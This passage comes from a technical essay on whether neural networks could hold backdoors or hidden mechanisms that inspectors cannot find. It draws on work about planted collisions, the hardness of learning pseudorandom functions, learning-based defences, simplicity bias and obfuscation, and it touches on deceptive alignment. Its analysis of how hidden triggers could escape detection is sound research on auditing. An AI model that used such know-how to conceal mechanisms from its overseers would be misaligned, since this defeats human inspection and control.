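A separate test used a single layer with 100 inputs. They planted a very close collision and ran three search algorithms. The algorithms could use 0, which leaves an input unchanged, as well as +1 and −1. The table gives the length of Az in units of √n. The last column, which is not from their paper, estimates the closest collision in an honest matrix by applying the counting argument to patterns that may include zeros.

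| Units (m) | Planted collision | Best found by the algorithms | Closest expected in an honest matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.03 | about 0.00003 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.09 | about 0.01 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.13 | about 0.07 |

Bogdanov and colleagues put the strength of the backdoor in planted matrices at roughly 10⁹, though dividing the best result found by the planted one gives 200 to 400 million. For 10 units and κ = 10⁻⁹, the expected number of sign patterns that give a collision this close in an honest matrix is about 10⁻⁶¹, so such collisions exist only if someone plants them. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge in their concluding remarks that planted and honest matrices are no longer statistically close when κ is very small. They think it plausible that no efficient test could tell the two apart even then, but they have not proved it.

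In the honest matrices, the gap between what exists and what the algorithms found is about 1,000-fold with 10 units, ninefold with 20 and twofold with 30. The twofold gap is at best very weak evidence of hidden structure.

Extreme closeness is unique to planted matrices only when pixels change by at most one level. If larger changes are allowed, honest networks may also contain very close collisions of a slightly different form. Bogdanov and colleagues (2025) show that when each entry can be any whole number from −B to B, the gap in the closest collisions shrinks like (2B + 1)^(−n/m), but efficient algorithms gain only about a factor of B. With 10 units, 100 pixels and changes of up to six levels, there are 13¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, so an honest matrix should have tens of thousands of collisions as close as the planted one.

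The searches were modest. The lattice algorithm LLL can recover a planted pattern if the collision is too close, and the reported tests of it only go up to 50 inputs. Bogdanov and colleagues expect rounding errors to make it fail beyond that. But 100 inputs is small by the standards of lattice cryptography, and someone could run LLL with more digits of precision. The argument for hardness depends mainly on the lattice proof for larger networks.

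### Hidden structure without a mechanism

These collisions meet the definition of hidden structure, because an honestly trained network has them and no efficient algorithm can find one from the weights. To be a hidden mechanism, they would also have to affect the network's behavior on inputs it could receive, and there is little sign that they do.

Ordinary inputs almost never collide. The frozen weights are drawn independently of the pictures, so the chance of a collision is easy to estimate. Suppose two fixed pictures count as colliding if all 256 of their first-layer sums differ by less than a tenth of the typical amount. The chance for one pair is about 10⁻²⁸¹. Fashion-MNIST has about 2.4 billion pairs of pictures, so the chance of even one collision is around 10⁻²⁷². This illustrates the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a 1984 result that random compression roughly preserves the distances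 within any modest set of points fixed in advance. An input has to depend on the weights in a very particular way to be an exception.

The trainer of the backdoored network can supply such an input, but nobody has z for the honest network, and the model doesn't contain it. Neither network has a part that checks whether an input contains z, whereas the electronic lock checks every code that someone types. A full record of the honest training would not help anyone find z, because the honest draw never used it.

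A collision could still cause harm if someone found it. For example, a face-recognition system might treat two different people as the same person. But under the lattice assumption, finding such a pair is infeasible, so attackers can't feasibly exploit one. Bogdanov and colleagues (2025) use this difficulty as a security tool. They round the output of a random compressing layer to make a short fingerprint of an image, which roughly preserves distances between images. There must be pairs of images whose distances aren't preserved, but even an attacker who knows all the weights can't find one.

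*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) claims that trained image classifiers already contain directions an attacker could use, but a simple linear classifier finds those directions efficiently.

The collisions exist as soon as the random weights are drawn, so gradient descent doesn't create them either. They persist while the rest of the network trains because the first layer is frozen. If training also adjusted that layer, its weights would depend on the data, and the proof that collisions are hard to find would no longer apply. Some collisions would still exist, because any layer that maps enough whole-number inputs into a small enough range must send some of them to nearly the same output. Nobody has shown whether these would be hard to find, or whether training could make a network's behaviour depend on them.

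## Can gradient descent learn a function that looks random?

A hidden mechanism, unlike the collisions in a frozen random layer, has to act on inputs the network could receive, so some part of the network must compute it. Without an attacker, that part would normally have to come from gradient descent. The strongest argument that this won't happen comes from learning theory. The most secure planted backdoors use functions that look random to anyone without the key. Training relies on examples, and no efficient algorithm can learn such a function from examples. By this argument, training can't produce one.

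The claim about examples has very good support. The conclusion goes further than that claim allows.

### Why examples don't give away the key

A pseudorandom function with a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ versions, one for each key. Suppose each version takes an input and returns a single bit. A learner sees some inputs with their output bits and must predict the bit for a new input. The examples contain enough information to identify the key, because each one rules out about half of the remaining keys. After 150 examples, probably only the right key is left. But finding it by elimination means going through all the keys.

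No efficient method can predict a pseudorandom function's outputs noticeably better than guessing. Suppose an efficient learner could predict the function's output bits on new inputs with 51% accuracy. On a truly random function, the same learner would be right only 50% of the time, because each output is an independent coin flip and can't be predicted from earlier ones. Anyone could then tell the two functions apart by running the learner and counting its correct predictions. But no efficient test can distinguish a pseudorandom function from a random one, so no such learner exists. The proof covers gradient descent on any architecture of reasonable size, since that is also an efficient algorithm.

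In 1986, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed how to build pseudorandom functions from any one-way function, which is a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. So if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn every program of reasonable length from examples. *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (Kearns and Valiant, 1994) extended this limit to much simpler classes of functions by treating an eavesdropper as a learner. In public-key cryptography anyone can encrypt a message, so an eavesdropper can generate as many examples of the decryption function as she likes by encrypting messages of her own. If she could learn the function from these examples, she could read other people's messages. So if the encryption is secure, the decryption function can't be learned efficiently from examples, even though the owner of the secret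 key can compute it with a short program.

Kearns and Valiant use this idea to prove that an efficient learner for constant-depth threshold circuits, which they describe as simplified neural networks, could break the RSA encryption system. This holds even if the learner does only slightly better than guessing, and whatever form its predictions take. *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* shows, under similar assumptions, that letting the learner choose which inputs to ask about doesn't help.

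### Three secret bits among fifty

A parity function is a simpler test of gradient descent. Its output depends on whether the number of 1s in a secret subset of the input bits is even or odd. For example, the input could have 50 bits, with bits 4, 17 and 32 as the secret subset. Parities are not pseudorandom, because each example gives a linear equation about the subset, and Gaussian elimination can solve for the subset with little more than 50 examples.

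Gradient descent needs partly right solutions to be rewarded. Suppose the target is the parity of bits 4, 17 and 32, and a network has found bits 4 and 17 but not 32. Its answer is wrong whenever bit 32 is 1, which is half of all inputs, so its accuracy is exactly 50%, the same as if it had found none of the bits. In general, any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, turned this into a bound on the gradient. Fix the network's weights, compute the gradient for each possible target function, and measure how much the gradient varies from one target to another. If there are N possible targets and no two of them are correlated, the variance is at most

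G²/N,

where G measures how strongly the network's output responds to changes in its weights. A small change in a weight alters the output by different amounts on different inputs. The gradient carries information about a target only to the extent that this pattern of changes correlates with it. The pattern has a total size of at most G², and N uncorrelated targets have to share it, so the average share is at most G²/N. The bound holds for every architecture.

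The typical signal is the square root of the variance, or G/√N. Averaging the gradient over B examples leaves sampling noise of roughly G/√B, so a trainer needs about N examples to reduce the noise to the level of the signal. The table applies this rough estimate to three cases.

| Secret subset | Candidates (N) | Typical signal, at most | Examples needed to see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits out of 50 | 19,600 | G/140 | about 20,000 |
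| Any subset of 30 bits | 1.1 billion | G/33,000 | about a billion |
| Any subset of 50 bits | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | G/34,000,000 | about 10¹⁵ |

A computer that tested a million candidates a second would check all 19,600 three-bit subsets of 50 bits in a fiftieth of a second, but would need about 36 years to check subsets of every size. In their experiments, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allowed subsets of any size and trained a network with one hidden layer. At around 30 bits, the network did no better than chance after a reasonable training time, although it had enough units to compute any parity.

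Gradient descent can learn parities with few secret bits. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many small networks on parities with 2 to 4 secret bits among 10 to 30. With at least one choice of step size, each main set-up reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the trials. Networks also learned parities with 3 secret bits among 50. For k secret bits among n, the number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a multiple of k, which is close to the proven minimum for algorithms that use only slightly noisy averages of the data.

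During these runs, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose suddenly. Barak and colleagues' analysis finds that the gradient is slightly different for the secret bits from the start, and that training keeps amplifying this difference, though the loss doesn't show it. They also give strong evidence that the network wasn't searching blindly until it got lucky, since a blind search sometimes succeeds almost at once and none of their million repeated runs did.

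The difference is only large enough for training to use when there are few possible sets of secret bits. Choosing 20 secret bits from 1,000 gives about 3.4 × 10⁴¹ possible sets. Even with few secret bits, the number of training steps eventually grew faster with problem size than expected from the results on small problems.

Once a network has learned a parity, though, it is easy to find which input bits the parity depends on. Anyone with the network can flip the bits one at a time and see which flips change the answer. Gradient descent can therefore fail to learn a function that an inspector could easily identify in a trained network. The argument from learning theory only addresses how hard a function is to learn, not how hard it is to find in finished weights.

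### Transformers that predict random number generators

Most software gets its random numbers from short programs whose outputs only look random. A linear congruential generator, one of the oldest kinds, multiplies the last number by a, adds c, divides by m and keeps the remainder. With a = 5, c = 3, m = 16 and a start of 7, it produces 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12 and so on. This sequence has patterns that are easy to miss. Odd and even numbers alternate, and the remainders after division by 4 repeat in the order 3, 2, 1, 0.

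In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to continue such sequences, and tested them on values of a and c that had not appeared in training. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) studied permuted congruential generators, which also scramble each number by shifting and rotating its binary digits, then output only some of them. NumPy, a standard package for scientific computing, uses one of these generators by default.

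| Generator | Modulus (m) | Accuracy | Outputs seen before predicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, same m as in training | up to 2³² | 100% | grows roughly as the fourth root of m |
| Linear, m not seen in training | up to 2¹⁶ | 60% (the threshold used) | grows slightly faster |
| Linear, only one binary digit shown | 2¹⁶ | 95% | 256 |
| Permuted, a separate network for each variant | 2¹⁶ | nearly 100% | 128 |
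| Several variants, one network for all | 2¹⁶ | over 90% | 512 |
| Permuted, one variant | 2²² | over 90% | about 1,000 |

These results are impressive, and those for permuted generators go beyond the published attacks in one respect, because those attacks assume that a and m are known. But none of these generators is meant to be secure, and the networks succeeded by exploiting regularities like the ones in the short example. Tao and colleagues analyzed a single-layer transformer and found that it copies the lowest binary digits from the number a power of two steps earlier and uses other earlier numbers to work out the rest. No one has yet fully explained how the networks for permuted generators work, but nothing suggests that a full explanation is infeasible.

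The number of outputs a network needs also rises quickly. For the permuted variant that Tao and Barkeshli studied most closely, a network needed about ½√m outputs to reach 90% accuracy, where m is the number of possible internal states, so every two extra binary digits in the generator's state doubled the requirement. The state of NumPy's generator has 128 binary digits. If the trend continued that far, a network would need about 9 × 10¹⁸ outputs. Cryptographers who know the generator's multiplier can recover its state from 64 outputs, using up to 20,000 hours of processor time.

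Tao and Barkeshli leave cryptographically secure generators to future work. In theory, transformers should fail on those, because predicting such a generator's output would mean breaking it.

At m = 2²⁰, networks trained from random weights reached only 4% accuracy after 75,000 steps. They got past this level when they started from weights that had already learned m = 2¹⁸, and did better still when the early training data also included a few easier sequences.

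### A starting network built for the purpose

Gradient descent can solve any learning problem that some efficient algorithm can solve from examples, and almost as accurately, if it starts from a suitable network and weights. Abbe and Sandon (2020) prove in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that someone can build such a network and choose its starting weights efficiently, without knowing the target function. Roughly, the starting network contains a simulated computer that uses some of the weights as its memory. The network is designed so that each gradient step writes into that memory what the simulated algorithm would have written.

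This includes parities of any size. The result is consistent with the bound on the gradient because the bound concerns the average gradient over all inputs, while Abbe and Sandon's method uses one example at a time. They pointed out in an earlier paper, *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018), that the gradients on a list of single examples can contain enough information to reconstruct the secret subset. Averaging over large batches removes this advantage. They prove that gradient descent with full gradients and a little noise cannot learn random parities, whatever its starting point.

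So any proof that gradient descent is weaker than other efficient learning methods must specify more about how training starts and how it uses the data. Gradient descent still can't learn pseudorandom functions, even by imitating another efficient algorithm, because no efficient algorithm can learn them from examples.

The construction could presumably also imitate the dishonest firm that trains a classifier, draws a secret key and adds an obfuscated check. Every update would be an ordinary gradient step, and the finished network would contain a hidden backdoor. But the program that hid the backdoor would have been in the starting weights, so whoever wrote it would be the adversary. A builder who put in an honest learning algorithm instead would not be an adversary, but then nothing in the construction would hide a mechanism.

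Ordinary training starts from independent random weights, which are extremely unlikely to contain a simulated computer with a suitable program. Abbe and Sandon also show that noisy full-gradient training from such weights cannot learn a typical parity. They conjecture that training from random weights fails whenever the target has almost no correlation with the functions that random networks compute, even without noise and with small batches. If they are right, universality has little bearing on training from scratch.

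Still, unusual starting weights can arise without anyone designing them. Developers routinely continue training networks that an earlier run produced, and the generator experiments show that this can succeed where training a fresh network fails. A series of ordinary runs might therefore learn something that no single run could. In those experiments, though, training rewarded the network for learning each easier generator. It would not reward a half-finished signature check, so it is not clear what easier tasks could lead up to a hidden mechanism.

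### Guessing a combination and setting one

The hardness theorems assume that a key already exists, that the learner sees examples made with it, and that the learner must predict further outputs for the same key. It would not contradict them if training ended at weights that compute a keyed function whose key came from the random initialization, because the network would not be matching a function that already existed.

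Weights that compute random-looking functions exist. *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) constructs transformers that reproduce linear congruential generators and the Mersenne Twister, which are common generators that aren't meant to be secure. Such weights also exist for secure functions, since a network of reasonable size can compute anything that an efficient program can.

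A network may even compute a random-looking function before any training. Das, Gollapudi and colleagues (2019), in *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks*, studied networks with random weights whose units output only +1 or −1. Each layer makes two similar inputs less alike. If the similarity of two inputs (the cosine of the angle between them) is c, the next layer reduces it on average to

(2/π) arcsin(c).

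If the layers are wide, a similarity of 0.9 falls to about 0.71 after one layer, 0.14 after five and 0.015 after ten. The output of a deep enough network therefore has almost no correlation with any function chosen in advance. Das and colleagues prove that algorithms relying on noisy averages can't efficiently learn these functions once the depth grows faster than the logarithm of the number of inputs. In their experiments, standard training methods also do much worse as depth increases. They offer some evidence, but no proof, that such networks are cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data in a way nobody can feasibly reverse.

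A function whose outputs look random may still hide nothing from someone who has the weights, because they can run the network and get the right answer for any input. To conceal something from an inspector, the function would also have to be hard to reverse. If the early layers behaved like a cryptographic hash, nobody could feasibly find an input that made them produce a particular pattern. If a later part of the network changed the output only when it received that pattern, the network would work like the electronic door lock. Training would have to build that later part and connect it to some behaviour, while keeping the early layers hard to reverse.

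We lack a reason to expect training to produce keyed behaviour. If the behaviour raised the loss on the training data, gradient descent would tend to remove it. If it lowered the loss because the data followed one particular key, gradient descent would again have to guess that key. If it had no effect on the loss, the gradient would not build it, so something else would have to favour it, such as training's bias towards functions with short descriptions.

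This reasoning doesn't cover tasks in which any key would do. For example, ordinary programs often scramble a record's name to choose where to store it, and many scrambling functions work equally well. If a network gained from scrambling its inputs in the same way, gradient descent could settle on whichever function was nearest to its random starting weights. The frozen random layers with hidden collisions are useful for a similar reason, since almost any random draw works. But for storage, a simple scramble that spreads records evenly is enough. Making it cryptographically strong would use more of the network without lowering the loss.

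Training data can also contain more than examples of a function's inputs and outputs. Language models are trained on published descriptions of encryption algorithms, and the hardness theorems don't rule out a model learning to carry out one of these algorithms. The model would still need a secret key, and a key copied from published text would not be secret.

### Learning as a defence

Limits on learning restrict what training can produce, but learning can also expose a backdoor. That is how the defender wins the backdoor game of Christiano and colleagues when the class of functions is efficiently learnable. Their theorem requires a single efficient algorithm that can learn any function in the class to any desired accuracy, whatever distribution the examples come from. The defender uses this algorithm as follows:

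1. Draw random inputs and record the suspect function's answers.
2. Learn a new function from these examples.
3. Compare the two functions' answers on the suspect input.
4. Repeat with new random inputs, and raise the alarm if most of the new functions disagree with the suspect one.

The method works because a backdoor changes very few answers. Suppose the altered function differs from the honest one on one input in a million. A sample of 200,000 random inputs has about an 82% chance of missing all the altered answers. A learner trained on only honest answers will probably predict the honest answer on the trigger, where the suspect function gives the opposite one. Repeating the process and taking a vote makes up for unlucky samples.

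Deep networks don't meet the theorem's condition. *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (2021) shows that networks only three layers deep are hard to learn if certain simple pseudorandom generators exist, even when the inputs follow a normal distribution. Deep networks may still be possible to defend, because defending can be easier than learning. Christiano and colleagues give the example of decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input's bits. When inputs are uniformly random, a defender can catch triggers by checking whether an input took unusually many questions. Christiano and colleagues know of no efficient way to learn such trees from random examples.

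The theorem needs an algorithm that can reproduce a network's behaviour from examples of its outputs. Ordinary training may not be such an algorithm, even for networks it produced. If a mechanism's key came from the random initialization of one run, a second run with a different initialization would almost certainly not reproduce it. The two networks would then disagree on inputs containing the trigger, which would help the defender. But the defender would still have to distinguish that disagreement from the many harmless ones that separately trained networks have on difficult inputs.

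A mechanism that reappears in every run would be harder to catch by comparing the suspect network with a newly trained one, because both might misbehave on the same inputs and the comparison would then reveal nothing. Christiano and colleagues consider learning-based defences unsatisfying for deceptive alignment because a similar learning process would have produced the deception. Someone with the training data and enough computing power to repeat the run could predict the mechanism's behaviour by training a copy, so it couldn't look random to them. But the copy wouldn't tell them which inputs trigger the mechanism.

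## Does training's preference for simple solutions keep hidden mechanisms out?

If a behaviour has no effect on the training loss, something other than the loss must determine whether the trained network has it. The usual candidate is simplicity bias, which is training's tendency to find functions with short descriptions among those that fit the data. Many researchers use this bias to explain why trained networks usually work on new inputs.

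A hidden mechanism makes a function more complicated, so training's preference for simple solutions works against it. This effect is much weaker for a mechanism that improves the network's predictions even slightly than for one that is inactive during training. The preference also may not stop a network from computing a simple function in a badly tangled way.

### The length of a description

A string of 128 bits that alternates between 0 and 1 can be described briefly as "01, 64 times". A string of 128 coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short descriptions than 128-bit strings. Fewer than one 128-bit string in 500 has a description at least ten bits shorter. The length of the shortest program that prints a string is its Kolmogorov complexity. The same measure can be applied to a function with finitely many inputs by listing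 its outputs as a string.

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff turned this into a theory of prediction in which a program's probability falls exponentially with its length. The theory's main limitation, as *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) describes it, is that a program's length depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in encryption command, encrypting something takes very little code. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so experimenters use stand-ins such as Lempel–Ziv complexity, which measures how much a string repeats itself and is related to the method behind zip files.

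### Networks drawn at random

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, looked for the bias in untrained networks. Their network took seven bits as input, passed them through two layers of 40 ReLU units and output one bit. Seven bits allow 128 inputs, so a list of 128 output bits fully describes a function, and there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible functions. They drew the weights at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function came up.

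Some functions came up again and again in the ten billion draws, and all the common ones had low Lempel–Ziv complexity. If every function were equally likely, the draws would almost certainly never have produced the same one twice. The counts fit a formula in which the r-th most common function has a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common one should appear about once in 89 draws. If the formula also holds for functions too rare to appear in the sample, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

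The theory behind the experiment gives an upper limit on the probability of a function f:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) approximates the length of its shortest description, and a and b depend on the network's design. A function with a long description must be rare, but the formula does not guarantee that any particular function with a short description is common.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of the bias toward simple functions by widening the spread of a network's random weights. Their networks had ten layers, with units that apply a smooth S-shaped curve called tanh. The number of functions with a K-bit description grows roughly as 2^K, so complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. With a narrow spread, a function's probability fell with its complexity fast enough to cancel this growth, so a random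 network was about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one. With a spread eight times wider, each of the simplest functions was still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that most random networks computed one of them.

The researchers then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs. The narrow-spread networks did much better on the other 64 when the target function was simple, and the function they learned most often was typically simpler than the target. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that networks strongly biased toward simplicity tend to leave out structure rather than add it.

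### How much of this survives training

An earlier study, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020), directly compared training networks with drawing them at random. In one experiment, the researchers trained a million networks on 10,000 images to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, then recorded how each network labelled 100 test images. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ ways to label those images, but a few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the results. The same labellings dominated when the researchers used a mathematical approximation to draw networks at random and keep only those that fitted the training images. They concluded that most of the bias is present before training starts, though settings such as batch size make smaller differences.

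Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, give gradient descent a larger role. In earlier experiments, random drawing did clearly worse than training with at most 32 examples, but about as well with many more. Pakman and colleagues estimated how many of the weight settings that fit the training images perfectly reach each level of test accuracy. To make this feasible, they allowed each of the roughly 76,000 weights in their basic network only two values. With 30 training images of handwritten digits, a typical perfect fit got 28.5% of the test images right, while gradient descent got 58.7%. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. So gradient descent favors some perfect fits over others, and this seems to matter most when the data leave much undetermined. Training data without triggers leave a network's answers to those triggers entirely undetermined,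 so random drawing may be a poor guide to them.

Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) also report, in *Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity*, that training moves networks with two-valued weights towards simplicity. But the newer accounts, which measure the simplicity of individual networks, have no proof connecting simplicity to success on new data, according to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a survey of explanations of this kind. Classical learning theory had such a proof for its own notion of simplicity. The survey also reports an argument that the bias towards simplicity comes from ReLU units and suits image classification much better than tables of data.

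A more basic limitation is that these experiments, though good evidence about a network's broad behaviour, could not have detected a rare exception to it. A seven-bit function has only 128 possible inputs, so anyone can test them all and nothing in its behaviour can stay hidden. In the digit experiment, two networks counted as computing the same function if they agreed on 100 images, even if one of them had a backdoor.

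### A cipher has a short program

AES, the most widely used cipher, scrambles a 128-bit block of data using a key that can be as short as 128 bits. A program for it fits in a kilobyte, or about 8,000 bits, and the key adds only 128 more. A full table of its outputs for one key would have 3.4 × 10³⁸ entries. The table has very low Kolmogorov complexity because the short program and key can generate all of it, but a compressor given only the outputs would find no pattern in them.

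A cipher that could hide a mechanism is therefore simple by one measure, because a short program can compute it, and complex by the other, because its outputs look random. The experiments used measures of the second kind, so they can't show that training favours functions with short programs when their outputs look random. They also don't show that training avoids such functions, because the seven-bit functions they tested are too small to be secure ciphers.

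A preference for simplicity can favour a cipher with a secret key. Suppose a training set includes 100 random-looking blocks, which are the numbers 1 to 100 encrypted with AES under one key. Writing out the blocks takes 12,800 bits, while a program that generates them using AES and the key takes about 8,200. An ideal search for short descriptions would find that program. Gradient descent would still fail to find it, because no known efficient method can recover the key from the blocks.

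Training may favour something closer to small circuits than to short programs. A program can run the same few instructions thousands of times, but a circuit has to lay out every step, and a circuit for AES takes tens of thousands of logic gates. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* argues that keeping a network's weights small already favours algorithmic simplicity very strongly, and it cites a 2025 proof by Jacot that relates weight size to circuit size. Measured by circuit size, a cipher is more complex than its program suggests, but a network with billions of weights would still have plenty of room for one.

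### What an idle mechanism costs

An AES-based check added to a network that already fits its data would compare part of each input with a secret pattern and change the output if they matched. Like the planted signature check, it would not change the training loss.

The simplicity experiments suggest a way to estimate how unlikely such a mechanism is. If a function's probability halves with every extra bit of description, as it roughly did in the narrow-spread networks, then including a particular 128-bit key makes the function 2¹²⁸ times less likely. But there are 2¹²⁸ possible keys and any of them would work, so the key doesn't change the chance of getting some mechanism of this kind.

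Whatever its key, every version of the mechanism needs a cipher, a comparison and a changed response. If these took only 1,000 bits, networks with such a check would be about 10³⁰¹ times less likely than networks without one. The exact number is unreliable because it extrapolates far beyond the tiny functions in which the pattern was seen. But the estimate would have to be wrong by hundreds of orders of magnitude before idle ciphers became likely.

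Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. If it shrinks weights by 0.01% per step, a weight that nothing else acts on falls to 37% of its original value after 10,000 steps and to less than 0.01% after 100,000. The loss pushes useful weights back up, but not the weights in an idle check. A mechanism could avoid this decay only by sharing its weights with something useful.

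Obfuscation makes the mechanism even bigger. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues write in *Towards general-purpose program obfuscation via local mixing* that the established methods with the best security proofs need prohibitive amounts of space and time. If obfuscation made a 30,000-gate check a thousand times larger, it would have 30 million gates, none of which would lower the loss.

The argument that a preference for simplicity keeps hidden mechanisms out depends heavily on the mechanism not improving the model's predictions. The minimum description length principle illustrates why. It adds the bits needed to describe a model to the bits needed to describe the data with the model's help, and favours the model with the smallest total. An 8,000-bit mechanism lowers that total once it saves more than 8,000 bits on the data. A language model trains on trillions of words, so a mechanism that saves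 one bit each time it helps would need to help only slightly more than 8,000 times. Simplicity therefore offers little protection against a mechanism that helps even occasionally, and disputes about whether simplicity favours deceptive models depend partly on this trade-off between the bits a mechanism adds and the bits it saves.

### More ways to be tangled than tidy

So far the comparison has been between functions. But a network could compute a simple function in an unreadable way, and there is a counting argument that most networks computing such a function should do so.

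*Circuit complexity and functionality* (Chamon, Ruckenstein and colleagues, 2023) makes the count for reversible circuits, whose inputs can always be worked out from their outputs. With ten wires and a standard set of gates, there are 460 possible gates at each step, and using any of them twice in a row changes nothing. If a function needs at least 100 gates and the circuit has 200, the spare gates could be 50 cancelling pairs, chosen in 460⁵⁰, or about 10¹³³, ways. A function that needs 140 gates leaves room for only 30 pairs, which can be chosen in about 10⁸⁰ ways.

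Simple functions thus have many more implementations, which is largely why randomly drawn networks favour them. But only a tiny share of those implementations are tidy. The crudest way to use up spare gates is in adjacent pairs that cancel, which are easy to spot and remove. In a typical 200-gate circuit, the spare gates would be mixed in with the useful ones. If someone started with one circuit and drew uniformly from all the 200-gate circuits for the same function, the result would reveal nothing more about the original circuit than its function, because the odds of drawing each circuit depend only on the function. Chamon and colleagues point out that such a draw obfuscates the circuit automatically. Spare capacity might therefore supply the obfuscator that ordinary training seems to lack.

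To do so, training would need to wander among networks with the same loss. The sampling noise from small batches does supply some random movement. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) analyses an idealised version in which the noise is equally strong in every direction. After a long enough time, the probability of finding the network at particular weights is proportional to

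e^(−C/T),

where C is the loss, including any penalty on the weights, and T reflects the amount of noise. Weights with equal loss are then equally likely, so a region's share depends on its volume. If tangled networks filled most of the low-loss region, training would probably end at one of them.

### Obfuscation by small random changes

Canetti and colleagues formally model how this kind of wandering could hide something. Their method replaces a short stretch of a reversible circuit with a random stretch that computes the same thing, and repeats this many times throughout the circuit. For example, it might insert a pair of gates that cancel each other, swap one of them past a neighbour that uses different wires, and then rewrite the gates around it. They compare the process to heat spreading through a material until no trace remains of where it started. The obfuscated circuit's length is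 proportional to the original's, with a factor that depends on the number of wires and the level of security, so the method adds much less overhead than established ones for long programs.

The method's security rests on new, unproven assumptions. One is that no efficient observer can distinguish a long random circuit for a given function from two separately randomised halves joined together. Canetti and colleagues acknowledge that even if this assumption is false, there may be no efficient way to show it. They also note that programmers have sold obfuscation tools based on local changes for decades, without formal guarantees, and that people have eventually broken all of them. So random local changes may be able to hide a program's workings, but the record of these tools suggests that haphazard local changes don't.

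Applying any of this to gradient descent is an inference with at least two serious gaps. One is that small steps may not reach a typical tangled circuit. Chamon and colleagues argue that the circuits for a function split into groups that no reasonably short series of local changes can connect. A short series of changes from one circuit to another would be a short proof that they compute the same function, and complexity theorists generally believe that some pairs of equivalent circuits have no such proof. The argument doesn't transfer directly to gradient descent, which can change all of a network's weights at once, but training also moves in small steps and stops after a limited time, so it may face a similar limit.

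The other gap seems more damaging. Each rewrite preserves the circuit's output on every possible input, so a backdoor in the original would survive, whereas drift in training preserves only the loss on the training data. If drift altered an idle signature check, the loss wouldn't change, so nothing would repair the damage. Drift that might tangle a network would therefore also tend to break any mechanism that never acts during training. It could more plausibly obscure a mechanism that training maintains because it helps lower the loss.

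### Solutions with room to move

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory gives a reason to doubt that tangled networks take up most of the space. A spare weight in a network can take almost any value if a later weight multiplies its effect by zero, whereas a spare gate in a reversible circuit has to do something that other gates undo.

Suppose a network has two weights, each between −1 and 1. If its loss is w₁², the second weight has no effect, and the loss is below one in a million whenever w₁ is within 0.001 of zero. This covers a thousandth of all possible settings. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², both weights must be close to zero, and less than a millionth of the settings have a loss that low. A network whose weights drifted at random would therefore spend over a thousand times as much time in the low-loss region under the first loss as under the second.

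More generally, the volume of weight space where the loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ. The exponent λ, called the local learning coefficient, is ½ for the first shape and 1 for the second. Solutions with low λ are called degenerate, meaning that many changes to the weights barely affect the loss. In the theory's standard approximation, with n training examples, each extra unit of λ makes a solution n times less likely at equal loss. With a million examples, ten extra units reduce its probability by a factor of 10⁶⁰.

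*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals et al., 2025) connects this to description length. It proves that a two-part code, which describes a model and then uses it to describe the data, can have an overhead that depends on λ. A solution surrounded by a large low-loss volume needs less precise weights, so it takes fewer bits to store. If training favours such solutions, it should favour compressible networks, and a tangled design in which every weight needs an exact value would be at a disadvantage. The theory doesn't show that this disadvantage is always enough to keep tangled solutions out, because there may be far more of them than tidy ones. The circuit count of 10¹³³ shows how large such numbers can get.

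An idle mechanism makes no difference to λ, since the training loss doesn't depend on it. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) distinguishes the volume of weights that keep the loss low from the volume that keep the network's behaviour nearly the same. Weights that the data don't constrain could in principle form a working signature check, but would do so in only a minute fraction of the low-loss volume. If they did, a developer who compressed the network by discarding whatever didn't affect the loss might well remove the check without knowing it was there.

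Training's preference for simple solutions wouldn't remove a mechanism that helps on the training data, and compression wouldn't necessarily make the mechanism readable. The shortest possible program for the electronic door lock would still contain only the scrambled version of the master code.

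## Must every surprising behaviour of a network have an explanation?

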